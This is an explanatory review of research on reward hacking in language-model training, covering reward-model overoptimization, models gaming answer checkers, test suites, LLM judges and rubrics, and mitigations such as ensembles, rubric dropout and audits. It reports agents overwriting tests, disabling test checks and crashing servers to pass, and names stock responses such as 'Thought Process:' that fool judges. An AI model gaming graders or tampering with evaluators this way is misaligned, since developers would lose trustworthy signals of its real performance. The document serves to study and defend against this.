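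Swapping 10% of the labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, so ordinary checks could easily miss the swapped labels. Wu also ran an experiment with 50 people that is more striking but less informative about training. After participants chose between two AI responses, Wu sometimes showed them the one they had rejected and asked them to justify choosing it. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. People's explanations are therefore poor evidence that a label is right, but 91% is not an error rate for the labels, because the participants had already made their choices.

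Reward models can also exaggerate weak patterns in good data. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more list-like while trying to keep everything else the same. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with human preference (−0.12) but positively with a reward model's preference (+0.36). On vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Further training on examples that penalised these features cut the average disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%.

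### Overoptimization without noisy raters

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, showed that training can exploit a reward model even when its labels contain no random errors. They replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They then fitted smaller reward models to these labels and optimized language models against those reward models.

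The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. When they picked the best of $n$ answers, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have drifted from what the original model would write. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (not the optimization strength above) depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and further optimization makes answers worse. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, while fewer than about 2,000 comparisons taught the reward models almost nothing.

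Gao and colleagues also worked out what independent random error in the scores would do. If true quality $X$ and the error $Z$ both follow normal distributions, each extra point of measured score brings on average

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true quality. If the two variances are equal, half of any apparent improvement is real. The fraction is always positive, so this kind of error makes progress look better than it is but can't make true quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the reward model saw in training. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping.

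Developers can collect human judgements of the new answers and refit the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting training into $k$ such rounds adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score, so each doubling of the number of rounds would add the same amount.

Later research has mostly extended these results. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern across model sizes and training methods. The pattern also appears in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, although *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a result in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion.

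Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added a rule for how much optimization a given amount of data can support. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further drift brings no reliable benefit and risks overoptimization. Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

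Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a large reward model. They repeated the test with labels drawn at random, with probabilities based on the difference in score, so that 33.6% of the labels marked the lower-scoring option as better. The gain still grew with the amount of data in roughly the same way, though the fit was slightly looser. They suspect that noisy labels need more data before the errors average out.

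Wu found that reversing every label on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal. That doesn't necessarily contradict the result from Aouad and colleagues, because reversed labels train a reward model on the wrong order, while the labels on very close pairs in their test were at worst random and so gave the model no information about the order.

### What a clean comparison would need

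None of these experiments isolates the effect of determinism. Researchers could do so by training three copies of a model on the same task, with the same optimizer and number of steps. For the first copy, a randomly chosen person would score each new answer. For the second, a frozen reward model fitted to the same people's earlier judgements would score the answers. The third would use the same reward model with fresh random error added to each score, to separate the effect of randomness from the effect of having a person look at each answer. Researchers would then use an answer key to measure how often each copy was right and how often its wrong answers won approval.

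The time needed for human scoring is one obstacle. Scoring eight answers to each of 10,000 questions at three minutes per answer would take 4,000 hours, compared with 150 hours for Wen and colleagues' whole human study.

They also trained models on the same tasks with a reward for actual correctness. Correctness improved, and the models' wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often, so flaws in the human-like rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, probably caused the earlier results. But both kinds of reward were fixed, so the comparison varied accuracy rather than randomness. Aouad and colleagues varied randomness only in the labels, before they froze the reward model. Egashira and colleagues' verifiers made fresh random errors throughout training, but the researchers had planted those errors, which followed a simpler pattern than people's mistakes do.

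Live human scoring would probably prevent some of the gaming. A person can notice that an answer is absurdly long even if no earlier rater saw one like it, and one rater's accidental choice would not become a permanent rule. But Wen and colleagues also used live evaluators, and invented evidence still convinced them.

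## How models game fixed automated graders

Developers also use automated graders that aren't designed to predict human preferences, such as answer checkers, test suites and judge models. These can all be nearly deterministic, but they check different things and so make different mistakes.

### Comparing answers with a key

When a rule-based answer checker makes a mistake, it has nearly always marked a correct answer wrong. The rule-based checker that Gupta and Joshi describe accepted no wrong answers on MATH-500, while the judge model accepted about a third of the wrong answers.

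Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *From Accuracy to Robustness* when they ran three popular rule-based checkers on answers from a strong maths model. More than 99% of the answers that passed were correct, but the checkers rejected about 14% of correct answers on average. For example, such rules can miss that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same. The checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, and more than 40% of correct answers to general science questions.

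Small choices in a grader's setup also affect its verdicts. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit by Xin in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Each configuration gives the same answer the same verdict every time, but a developer who switches configurations will change many verdicts.

To see how these errors affect training, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same maths problems with different graders. One grader was a rule-based checker alone. The others added a small judge model that rechecked every answer the rules had rejected, to accept correct answers written in unusual forms. GPT-4o separately graded samples throughout training to check whether the rewards still reflected correct answers.

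| Grader | Share of answers passed by the judge that were correct | Share of correct answers that the judge passed | Best average score after training | Did rewards stop tracking correctness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | – | – | 55.0% | No |
| Rules plus an off-the-shelf judge | 68% | 49% | 57.3% | No |
| Rules plus the same judge after fine-tuning | 73% | 62% | 55.6% | Yes, from about iteration 450 |

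The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but it was the one that failed when used in training. The model learned to submit a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of gibberish. The model's rewards jumped while its correctness, as measured by GPT-4o, fell.

Fine-tuning may not be the only reason. Huang and colleagues also added the original question to the fine-tuned judge's prompt, and other experiments suggest that judges are easier to game when they see the question. The off-the-shelf judge could also be gamed. In a separate test, it accepted 23.6% of responses that contained only empty symbols. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to exploit this.

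Another judge, xVerify, resisted gaming throughout training even though its prompt included the question. It outputs a verdict directly, whereas the fine-tuned judge writes out its reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that misleading text in a response can lead this reasoning to the wrong verdict.

### Running tests and scripts

A test suite runs a program on only some inputs, so it tends to pass programs that fail on others. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, in which running 80 times as many tests lowered models' success rates by up to 29%.

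In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often a model can beat a test suite when it deliberately tries to. The audit used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix a real software bug and a test suite decides whether it succeeded. On 22.4% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. (Gupta and Joshi report 28.5%, from an earlier version of the audit.) Both models faced the same tests, so the false positive rate of a fixed test suite depends on the model being tested.

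Models submit far fewer wrong patches when they are just trying to fix the bug. Rajan also sampled successful attempts from Open-SWE-Traces, a collection of coding attempts released by NVIDIA, and found that 2.3% were wrong fixes. Reinforcement learning could push a model from the lower rate toward the higher one, since it rewards whatever passes. The experiment with MBPP's incomplete tests showed that this doesn't always happen.

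Adding tests can also cause a grader to reject correct fixes. In the version of the audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, a language model wrote new tests to close the gaps, but 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the reference fix.

Some graders have simpler flaws. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a grader may run only the tests a model can see, or treat printed output as proof that a program works. A model can then pass without writing the function it was asked for.

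Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the center's logs for cases where models had cheated on evaluations. On SWE-bench Verified, some models disabled the checks inside the tests, and succeeded this way in at least 0.2% of logs. On an internal version of CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, agents were supposed to exploit a particular vulnerability, but some crashed the server instead. The grading script counted this as a success in at least 4.8% of logs.

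How often agents cheat also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi report a benchmark by Thaman in which 13 leading models used software tools to complete tasks that scripts then graded. Their exploit rates ranged from 0% to 22.3%. Closing loopholes in the environment cut the rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the share of tasks completed, so the agents probably didn't need the exploits to do well.

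A script without bugs can also check too little. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models had to find a rule that explained a set of examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The checker tested only whether a proposed rule gave every example the right label. Some models passed by listing each train with its direction instead of looking for a pattern. The paper reports this behavior in GPT-5 and Olmo3, which were trained with verifiable rewards, but not in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral.

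According to Gupta and Joshi, one model used this shortcut on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. When Helff and colleagues trained a model against the checker, its reward and true score began to diverge at about step 250. The gap stayed near zero when a rule also had to work on a restated version of the same puzzle, where listing the original trains doesn't help.

An agent that can edit the grader's files can game it even more easily. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models in an environment that let them overwrite the tests, and two learned to do it. The researchers then trained six models on example solutions before reinforcement learning. Only 1.2% of the examples overwrote the tests, but two of the six models began doing so within 100 steps, and their real success rate collapsed.

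### Asking a model to judge

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, investigated judge models after one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on general questions, and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B judged each response against a reference answer. Partway through, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). After training, they gave the model 5,000 new questions, and 94.26% of its responses consisted only of "Thought Process:". Most of the rest were other stock openings. The judge passed about 90% of these responses.

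Zhao and colleagues then tested judges with ten responses that contained no answer, including punctuation marks, a blank space and stock openings. They used questions from five datasets and set the temperature to zero, so the judges did no random sampling. They also measured how well the judges agreed with people on ordinary answers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

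| Judge | Agreement with people on ordinary answers | Empty responses accepted, on average | Highest rate for any response and dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted empty responses more than four times as often. A developer who checks a judge only on ordinary answers won't notice this weakness, because they are hardly ever empty.

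Zhao and colleagues trained Master-RM-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, to judge answers. Its training data included 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 bare opening sentences labelled as wrong. None of the ten test responses was among them, so the model's resistance carried over to responses it had not seen. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether this resistance would last through reinforcement learning.

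The Qwen judges with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted more empty responses than those with 7 and 14 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge sometimes solves the question itself and compares the reference answer with its own solution instead of with the response. In support of this explanation, removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of empty responses from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder maths. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended questions, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

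In the main tests, the general-purpose judges answered only yes or no, with no written reasoning that a response could steer. They still accepted empty responses, so giving a direct verdict can't by itself explain why xVerify held up. Its training to separate right answers from wrong ones may have mattered more.

Zhao and colleagues also tested judges that used random sampling. Each judge reasoned step by step five times at a low temperature, and the majority verdict counted. Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate for empty responses fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on one general dataset but rose from 87.6% to 95.5% on GSM8K. The researchers changed the instructions, the temperature and the number of verdicts together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomness, but it shows that a judge can sample its verdicts and still accept nearly every empty response.

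In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, however, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) tested four judges, run at temperature zero, that compared responses with a reference answer. They had models pad their responses, hedge between several answers when unsure, or give the correct answer first and contradict it later. These tricks usually lowered scores. On one benchmark, hedging turned a fail into a pass on at most 9.4% of questions when the judge could only pass or fail a response. When the judge could give partial credit, hedging raised the score on 13% to 49% of questions, counting even tiny increases.

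Khatore and colleagues used the same instructions for every question and never adjusted them in response to the scores. Reinforcement learning automatically adjusts a model in response to its scores, so a judge that withstands a few tricks chosen in advance may still fail when a model is trained against it.

### Why one deterministic grader resists and another fails

A rule-based checker and an LLM judge with sampling switched off are about equally deterministic, and a model could in principle learn to trigger mistakes in either. They differ mainly in how much the model would gain from those mistakes.

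Moya and colleagues divide the responses that a verifier accepts into correct ones and accepted errors. For any question, the chance of a reward is

$$P(\text{accepted}) = P(\text{accepted and correct}) + P(\text{accepted and wrong}).$$

Training raises a model's total score, whether the gain comes from correct answers or from errors the grader accepts. The model therefore games the grader when it is easier to get more errors accepted than to give more correct answers.

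An answer checker is hard to game because a response passes only if its final answer counts as equal to the key, and the key changes with every question. Even the checker that accepted answers off by one saved a model little work, because reaching 12,409 takes nearly as much work as finding 12,408. The verifier that accepted anything within 10% saved more, since estimating a sum is easier than calculating it.

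A model could also answer "2" every time, but it would pass only when the answer key was 2. If that is true of 3% of questions, the trick earns an average reward of 0.03, and a model that can solve more than 3% of the problems earns more by solving them. Answering "Thought Process:" earned about 0.9, so a model would have to get more than about 90% of the questions right before honest answers earned more.

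This also explains why the logic checker failed even though it is an ordinary program with fixed rules. Listing the trains is easier than finding a pattern, and it works on every puzzle.

A model also has to stumble on an exploit before training can reinforce it. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 500 maths problems with Qwen3-30B as the judge, and repeated the run ten times with different random seeds. In five of the runs, the judge passed at least 200 wrong responses out of 8,000, which the paper counts as a collapse. With an easier set of problems, three of ten runs collapsed. Across both sets, 88% of the wrong responses that passed were empty.

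The judge was the same in every run, so chance in the model's sampling affected which runs collapsed. A response with a one in 8,000 chance of appearing each time would appear at least once in about 63% of runs of this length, but one appearance might not be enough for the model to learn it.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the judge to reject responses of this kind and repeated the experiment, and none of the runs collapsed. On the harder problems, the average number of wrong responses that passed fell from 655 to 42, and the model's measured accuracy rose from 15.4% to 19.0%. Fine-tuning changed which responses the judge accepted, but its verdicts were no less predictable. This is the closest available comparison between two deterministic graders in otherwise identical training, and only the original judge failed.

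The experiment used a very small model. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model against the original judge, it solved more problems and the judge accepted fewer of its wrong responses, between 96 and 191 in each of three runs. In Rajan's audit, by contrast, the newer model found more wrong patches that passed. The results are compatible because Rajan's attackers were trying to beat the tests, whereas Li and colleagues' model was learning whatever earned the most reward. A more capable model can find more exploits, but it has less to gain from them on problems it can solve honestly.

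Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Wu and Tang that fits this explanation. Models that could modify their evaluator tried to do so early in training, failed and stopped. They later tried again and succeeded, most readily when legitimate solutions were rare. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up tampering with the evaluator in 99.9% of its attempts and solving only 1.2% of the problems.

### When the criteria are wrong

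For open-ended tasks, developers often have a language model write a rubric that lists criteria and assigns points to each. A judge then uses the rubric to score answers. Even a judge that follows it exactly will reward bad answers if the criteria are wrong.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The evidence included no trials on preventing infection, so an honest answer had to say that nobody could calculate the probability. But the rubric, written by Claude Sonnet, gave full marks on one criterion for answering "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant that the drug never worked. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

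Qin and colleagues had eleven models write rubrics for 150 such questions. Another model read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score well. A rubric counted as exploited if this answer scored at least as high as an honest one while making claims that the evidence didn't support. This happened on 8% to 26% of questions, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. On 45 questions chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the lowest rate was 36%. Rubrics based on a prepared list of what the evidence did and didn't support failed on none of the 45. The attacker and judge stayed the same across these tests, so the weakness lay in the criteria.

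The exact rates are uncertain because another language model decided which claims were unsupported. When Qin and colleagues changed only that model's setup, the measured rate for one set of 45 rubrics rose from 33% to 76% or 67%, depending on the setup. The attacker could also read the rubric, whereas a model in training would usually have to infer the rubric's weaknesses from the scores.

A better judge solves only part of the problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Mahmoud and colleagues used rubrics to train models on medical questions. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. But other judges who compared answers without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% of prompts.

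Proof checkers have a similar weakness, even though they are among the strictest graders in use. Lean, a widely used one, accepts a proof only if every step follows and the proof establishes a given formal statement. Someone still has to translate the original problem into that statement. If the translator accidentally limits a claim about prime numbers to even primes greater than two, the statement is trivially true because no such numbers exist, and a proof of it can pass without solving the intended problem.

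Gupta and Joshi report that Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman audited five Lean benchmarks and recorded 4,833 findings, 398 of which they proved mechanically. Some statements were trivially true, which inflates scores. Others were impossible to prove, so even a perfect solver would fail.

The risk is probably greater when software translates each answer automatically, because nobody checks the formal statement before the proof earns a reward. Gupta and Joshi cite one system that translated answers into formal statements and then proved them. Of the answers it accepted, 15.5% were wrong even though Lean had verified the proofs.

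## Whether mixing, averaging or auditing graders helps when gaming is cheap

A developer who can't find a grader without loopholes may still be able to combine several, hoping that each makes up for the loopholes in the others. Research on strategic classification gives some support for this, since mixing two rules can deter applicants from gaming when it takes a moderate amount of money or effort. But a language model needs almost none to open an answer with "Certainly".

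### Two graders with different triggers

Suppose grader A passes every correct answer and anything containing "Certainly", while grader B passes every correct answer and anything containing "In summary". A developer could draw one grader at random for each answer, average the two verdicts, or pass an answer only if both graders do. A wrong answer then earns these rewards on average:

| Scheme | No trigger | One trigger | Both triggers |
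|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one grader at random | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average both graders | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Require both to pass | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Drawing one grader at random and averaging the two give the same expected reward, so a learner that maximises its average score has the same incentive under either. If a model is right 40% of the time with or without the phrases, adding one phrase raises its average reward from 0.4 to 0.7, and adding both raises it to 1. Requiring both graders to pass an answer removes the gain from a single phrase. But the model can easily put both phrases in one answer, and all three schemes pass any answer that contains both.

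Requiring both graders to pass an answer can still make the exploit harder to find. If each phrase appears by chance in 1% of answers, both appear in about one answer in 10,000. A run that samples 256 answers per step would produce an answer with both phrases about once every 39 steps, but about five answers per step with at least one. The other two schemes also let the model learn the phrases one at a time, because each phrase raises the reward on its own. The stricter scheme rejects more good work, however. Two graders that independently fail 10% of correct answers will together fail 19%.

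In GRPO, drawing one grader at random isn't quite equivalent to averaging the graders, because the algorithm rescales rewards within each group. If a group contains four wrong answers, two of which include "Certainly", and only grader A rewards that word, averaging gives rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. GRPO turns these into weights of +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same weights it would assign if the word had earned the full reward of 1. If the developer instead draws one grader for the whole group, the weights are the same when the draw picks A and all zero when it picks B. The random draw therefore halves the average push towards the word but doesn't change its direction.

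Mixing helps more when the graders' triggers conflict. Suppose A passes any answer under 20 words and B passes any answer over 500. No answer can be both, so a wrong answer has an expected score of at most 0.5 if one grader is drawn at random or the two scores are averaged, and 0 if both graders must pass it. If these very short and very long answers are always wrong, honest work scores higher once the model gets more than half the questions right. The mixtures that Geary and Gouk studied also deter gaming because satisfying both rules at once is hard.

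### What a second judge would change

How often a trick has to pay before a model learns it is something Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, measured. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, against seven judge models, using one judge per run. The model hardly ever produced known tricks by itself, so they first fine-tuned it on data in which they had planted 14 of them at different rates. They then calculated each trick's exposure, the number of times per training step that it should earn a reward at the start:

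$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per step (256), $\hat p$ is the share of the starting model's answers that use the trick, and FPR is the share of questions on which the judge accepts the trick. In all 12 main runs where the model exploited a trick, it first exploited the one with the highest exposure. The trick the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. Doubling a trick's exposure roughly halved the number of steps before the model exploited it.

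Of these judges, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of questions, while xVerify accepted each trick on at most 0.4%. A fifty-fifty random draw between them would accept the brace on roughly 32% of questions, half the rate of R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B alone, so the model would take about twice as long to exploit it. Requiring both judges to accept an answer would cut the rate to 0.4% or less, but so would using xVerify alone. When a developer knows which judge is better, randomly mixing in a worse one only adds back the tricks that the worse one accepts.

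In each of four runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one trick with a rule, and the model exploited another. Exposure, calculated before training, correctly predicted the new trick in three of the four. The study didn't test combinations of judges, but a second judge that catches only the first judge's best-known flaw may have a similarly limited effect.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Combining judges works best when they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine leading language models from seven families. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people.

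On the main set of 1,000 items, the errors of any two judges had an average correlation $\bar\phi$ of 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that would be worth as much as the panel of $k$ judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times0.391} \approx 2.18.$$

More judges of the same kind would hardly help, since the figure can never exceed $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Unanimity wasn't a reliable safeguard either, since the judges were wrong on 9% of the items where all nine agreed.

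Some of these mistakes may have been close calls, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Gupta and Joshi report that another method, which estimates the errors judges share, neutralised two of the stock responses known to fool AI judges. Neither study trained a model against a panel.

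Shared mistakes could matter more in training than in these tests, because a fixed set of items contains only the mistakes that happen to come up, while training rewards a model for producing answers that the whole panel wrongly accepts. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model to win higher scores from a single AI judge, and suggested a further risk, that training against a jury might make the learned tricks work better on judges not used in training. The paper did not test this because so many calls to outside judges would have been expensive and unreliable.

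### Averaging reward models

Developers have tested combinations of reward models more thoroughly. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways to combine their scores: averaging them, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty from the average when the models disagree.

Suppose three reward models each give an honest answer 6 points, and give a trick 5, 5 and 11. If the developer averages the scores, the trick wins by 7 points to 6 because one model badly overrates it. If the developer uses the lowest score, the trick loses by 5 points to 6. A third method is to subtract $\lambda$ times the variance from the average. The variance of the trick's scores is 8, so the honest answer wins if $\lambda$ is above 0.125. Taking the lowest score protects against a trick as long as at least one model doesn't overrate it, but if all three models give the trick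 11 points, it wins under all three methods.

The benefit of averaging therefore depends on how the models come to differ. *Helping or Herding* (2023) compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning. In one test with the smallest reward models and a weak penalty on drifting from the starting model, averaging the separately pretrained members led to a final score of 1.22, against 0.04 for those with shared pretraining. With twice the penalty, the scores were 1.75 and 1.50. Separate pretraining helped more under the weaker penalty, which left the model freer to exploit the scores. *Helping or Herding* concludes that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

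### Scoring a random part of the rubric

None of these ensembles changes at random during training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of randomness alone. They trained Qwen3 models to answer medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini to mark each answer against a list of about 30 criteria. At every step they ignored a random subset of the criteria, usually 30% or 50% of them. They used the same remaining criteria for all 16 answers to a question, so the comparison between answers was fair.

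To check whether the answers were really improving, they had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark answers to questions from other benchmarks. These are the average scores it gave between steps 400 and 600:

| Model size and subject | All criteria | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8 billion parameters, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
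| 4 billion parameters, medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4 billion parameters, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropping criteria didn't stop the gaming. The largest model's science score peaked near step 200, then fell by 21.5 points with all criteria and by 16.4 points with half dropped. Peak scores were about the same, so most of the benefit came from a slower decline. In a separate series on medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

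The judge and the criteria were the same in every run, so a greater variety of graders can't explain the gains. Dropout changes how much an answer's lead over its group varies from step to step, but not which answers do best on average. If a developer drops each criterion with probability $f$, the average lead shrinks to $1-f$ of its former size, and GRPO's rescaling cancels this shrinkage because it applies equally to every answer.

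Two answers might both lead their group by 4 points, one by gaining all 4 on a single criterion and the other by gaining 1 on each of four. If half the criteria are dropped at random, both lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. Yang and colleagues suggest that the noisier signal makes tricks that satisfy one criterion slower to learn, though they present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

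Overlapping criteria may weaken the protection. A trick that satisfies one criterion usually satisfies others that require nearly the same thing, so dropping only one leaves the trick's reward in place. Yang and colleagues tested a variant of the method that groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together. It raised scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points compared with dropping criteria separately, which supports this explanation.

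The smaller gains are uncertain because nearly every result comes from a single training run. Yang and colleagues repeated only one run with ordinary dropout, using the 4-billion-parameter model on medicine. It scored 26.2% the first time and 23.1% the second, which is no better than the 23.2% without dropout. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance. The experiment also had no comparison run that kept every criterion and added an equal amount of random noise to the score, so it can't show whether unpredictable criteria are better than other kinds of noise.

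Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment that rotates judges or hidden tests during training. In their survey of work up to September 2026, Gupta and Joshi also list combining judges as untested in reinforcement learning. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses one frozen judge throughout and changes its input by training a model to play both sides of a debate. To separate the effect of randomness from that of diversity, researchers could compare drawing one judge from a panel for each group of answers with averaging the scores of all the judges on the same panel.

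### Occasional correct verdicts

Combining flawed graders adds no information beyond what they already have. In their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues instead added some correct verdicts by replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals during training.

Using the perfect verifier on one step in ten was enough to keep the stalled runs from plateauing, though training was slower. The models usually kept using the trigger, so the faulty verifier soon passed every answer and stopped affecting training. The models then learned arithmetic from the steps that used the perfect verifier.

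The same schedule only slightly delayed the collapse caused by a more harmful trigger. Egashira and colleagues had to use the perfect verifier on every second step to prevent collapse. The difference in average reward may explain why. A wrong answer that always fools the faulty verifier still earns 0.9 on average if the perfect verifier grades one step in ten, but only 0.5 if it grades every second step. That is the same average reward as with the half-working trigger, which the models had failed to exploit.

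The perfect verifier was used at fixed intervals, but a developer wouldn't need to hide the schedule from a model like this one. The model couldn't tell from the question which verifier would grade its answer, so it couldn't behave well only on the checked steps, as some American cities did on days when air quality was monitored. A fixed schedule would be much less useful with an agent that could tell which verifier it faced.

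### Why rewards alone can't reveal the errors

Moya and colleagues prove that looking for signs of gaming in the training data can't, in general, substitute for correct verdicts if the data contain no information about correctness apart from the verifier's verdicts.

Suppose a model is trained on the same questions with the same verifier in two worlds, and the verifier accepts wrong answers in only one of them. The verifier gives identical rewards in both, so the model learns the same things and the logs look the same. An alarm based on those logs that goes off 80% of the time in the world with errors must go off just as often in the other. Even a developer who knows that some accepted answers are wrong can't tell from the logs which ones, and no automatic correction based on the logs alone is guaranteed to reduce errors without also reducing correct answers.

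Reward can rise while correctness falls. Suppose the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 60% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 20% to 40%. Accepted correct answers then fall from 40% to 36% of all answers. Moya and colleagues show that this shift can reinforce itself, because each update reinforces errors more when a larger share of accepted answers are wrong. In a simple simulation, correctness rose throughout when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell throughout when 50% were wrong.

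Developers can sometimes spot gaming, which is consistent with the proof. A reader can see that a single colon doesn't answer the question, but only by using knowledge that the verifier lacked. Using several judges can also expose some errors, since at least one must be wrong when they disagree. The proof still applies to answers that every judge accepts.

### Auditing some of the accepted answers

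Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted answers to find out whether they are really correct, then training to make the audited errors less likely. This could also suppress correct answers that resemble the errors, so the method removes any part of the correction that would change how fast overall acceptance grows. Their model assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer, so overall acceptance is the probability of a correct answer plus the probability of an accepted error. If the correction makes errors less likely without changing the growth of that total, it must make correct answers more likely.

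They tested this on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it was an easy way to pass. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject, then ran GRPO for 20 rounds.

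| Audits during training | Correct answers on test questions |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| A random quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |
| Every accepted answer | 97.2% |

Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, so its verdicts barely revealed the failure. Auditing a quarter of the answers worked nearly as well as auditing them all, probably because copying the hint was the only common trick and catching a few cases was enough to discourage it. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the audits cover every kind of error the model makes. A grader with many rare and unrelated loopholes would probably need more auditing.

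Choosing which answers to check can matter as much as how many. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model learned from its own labels. True labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose them at random.

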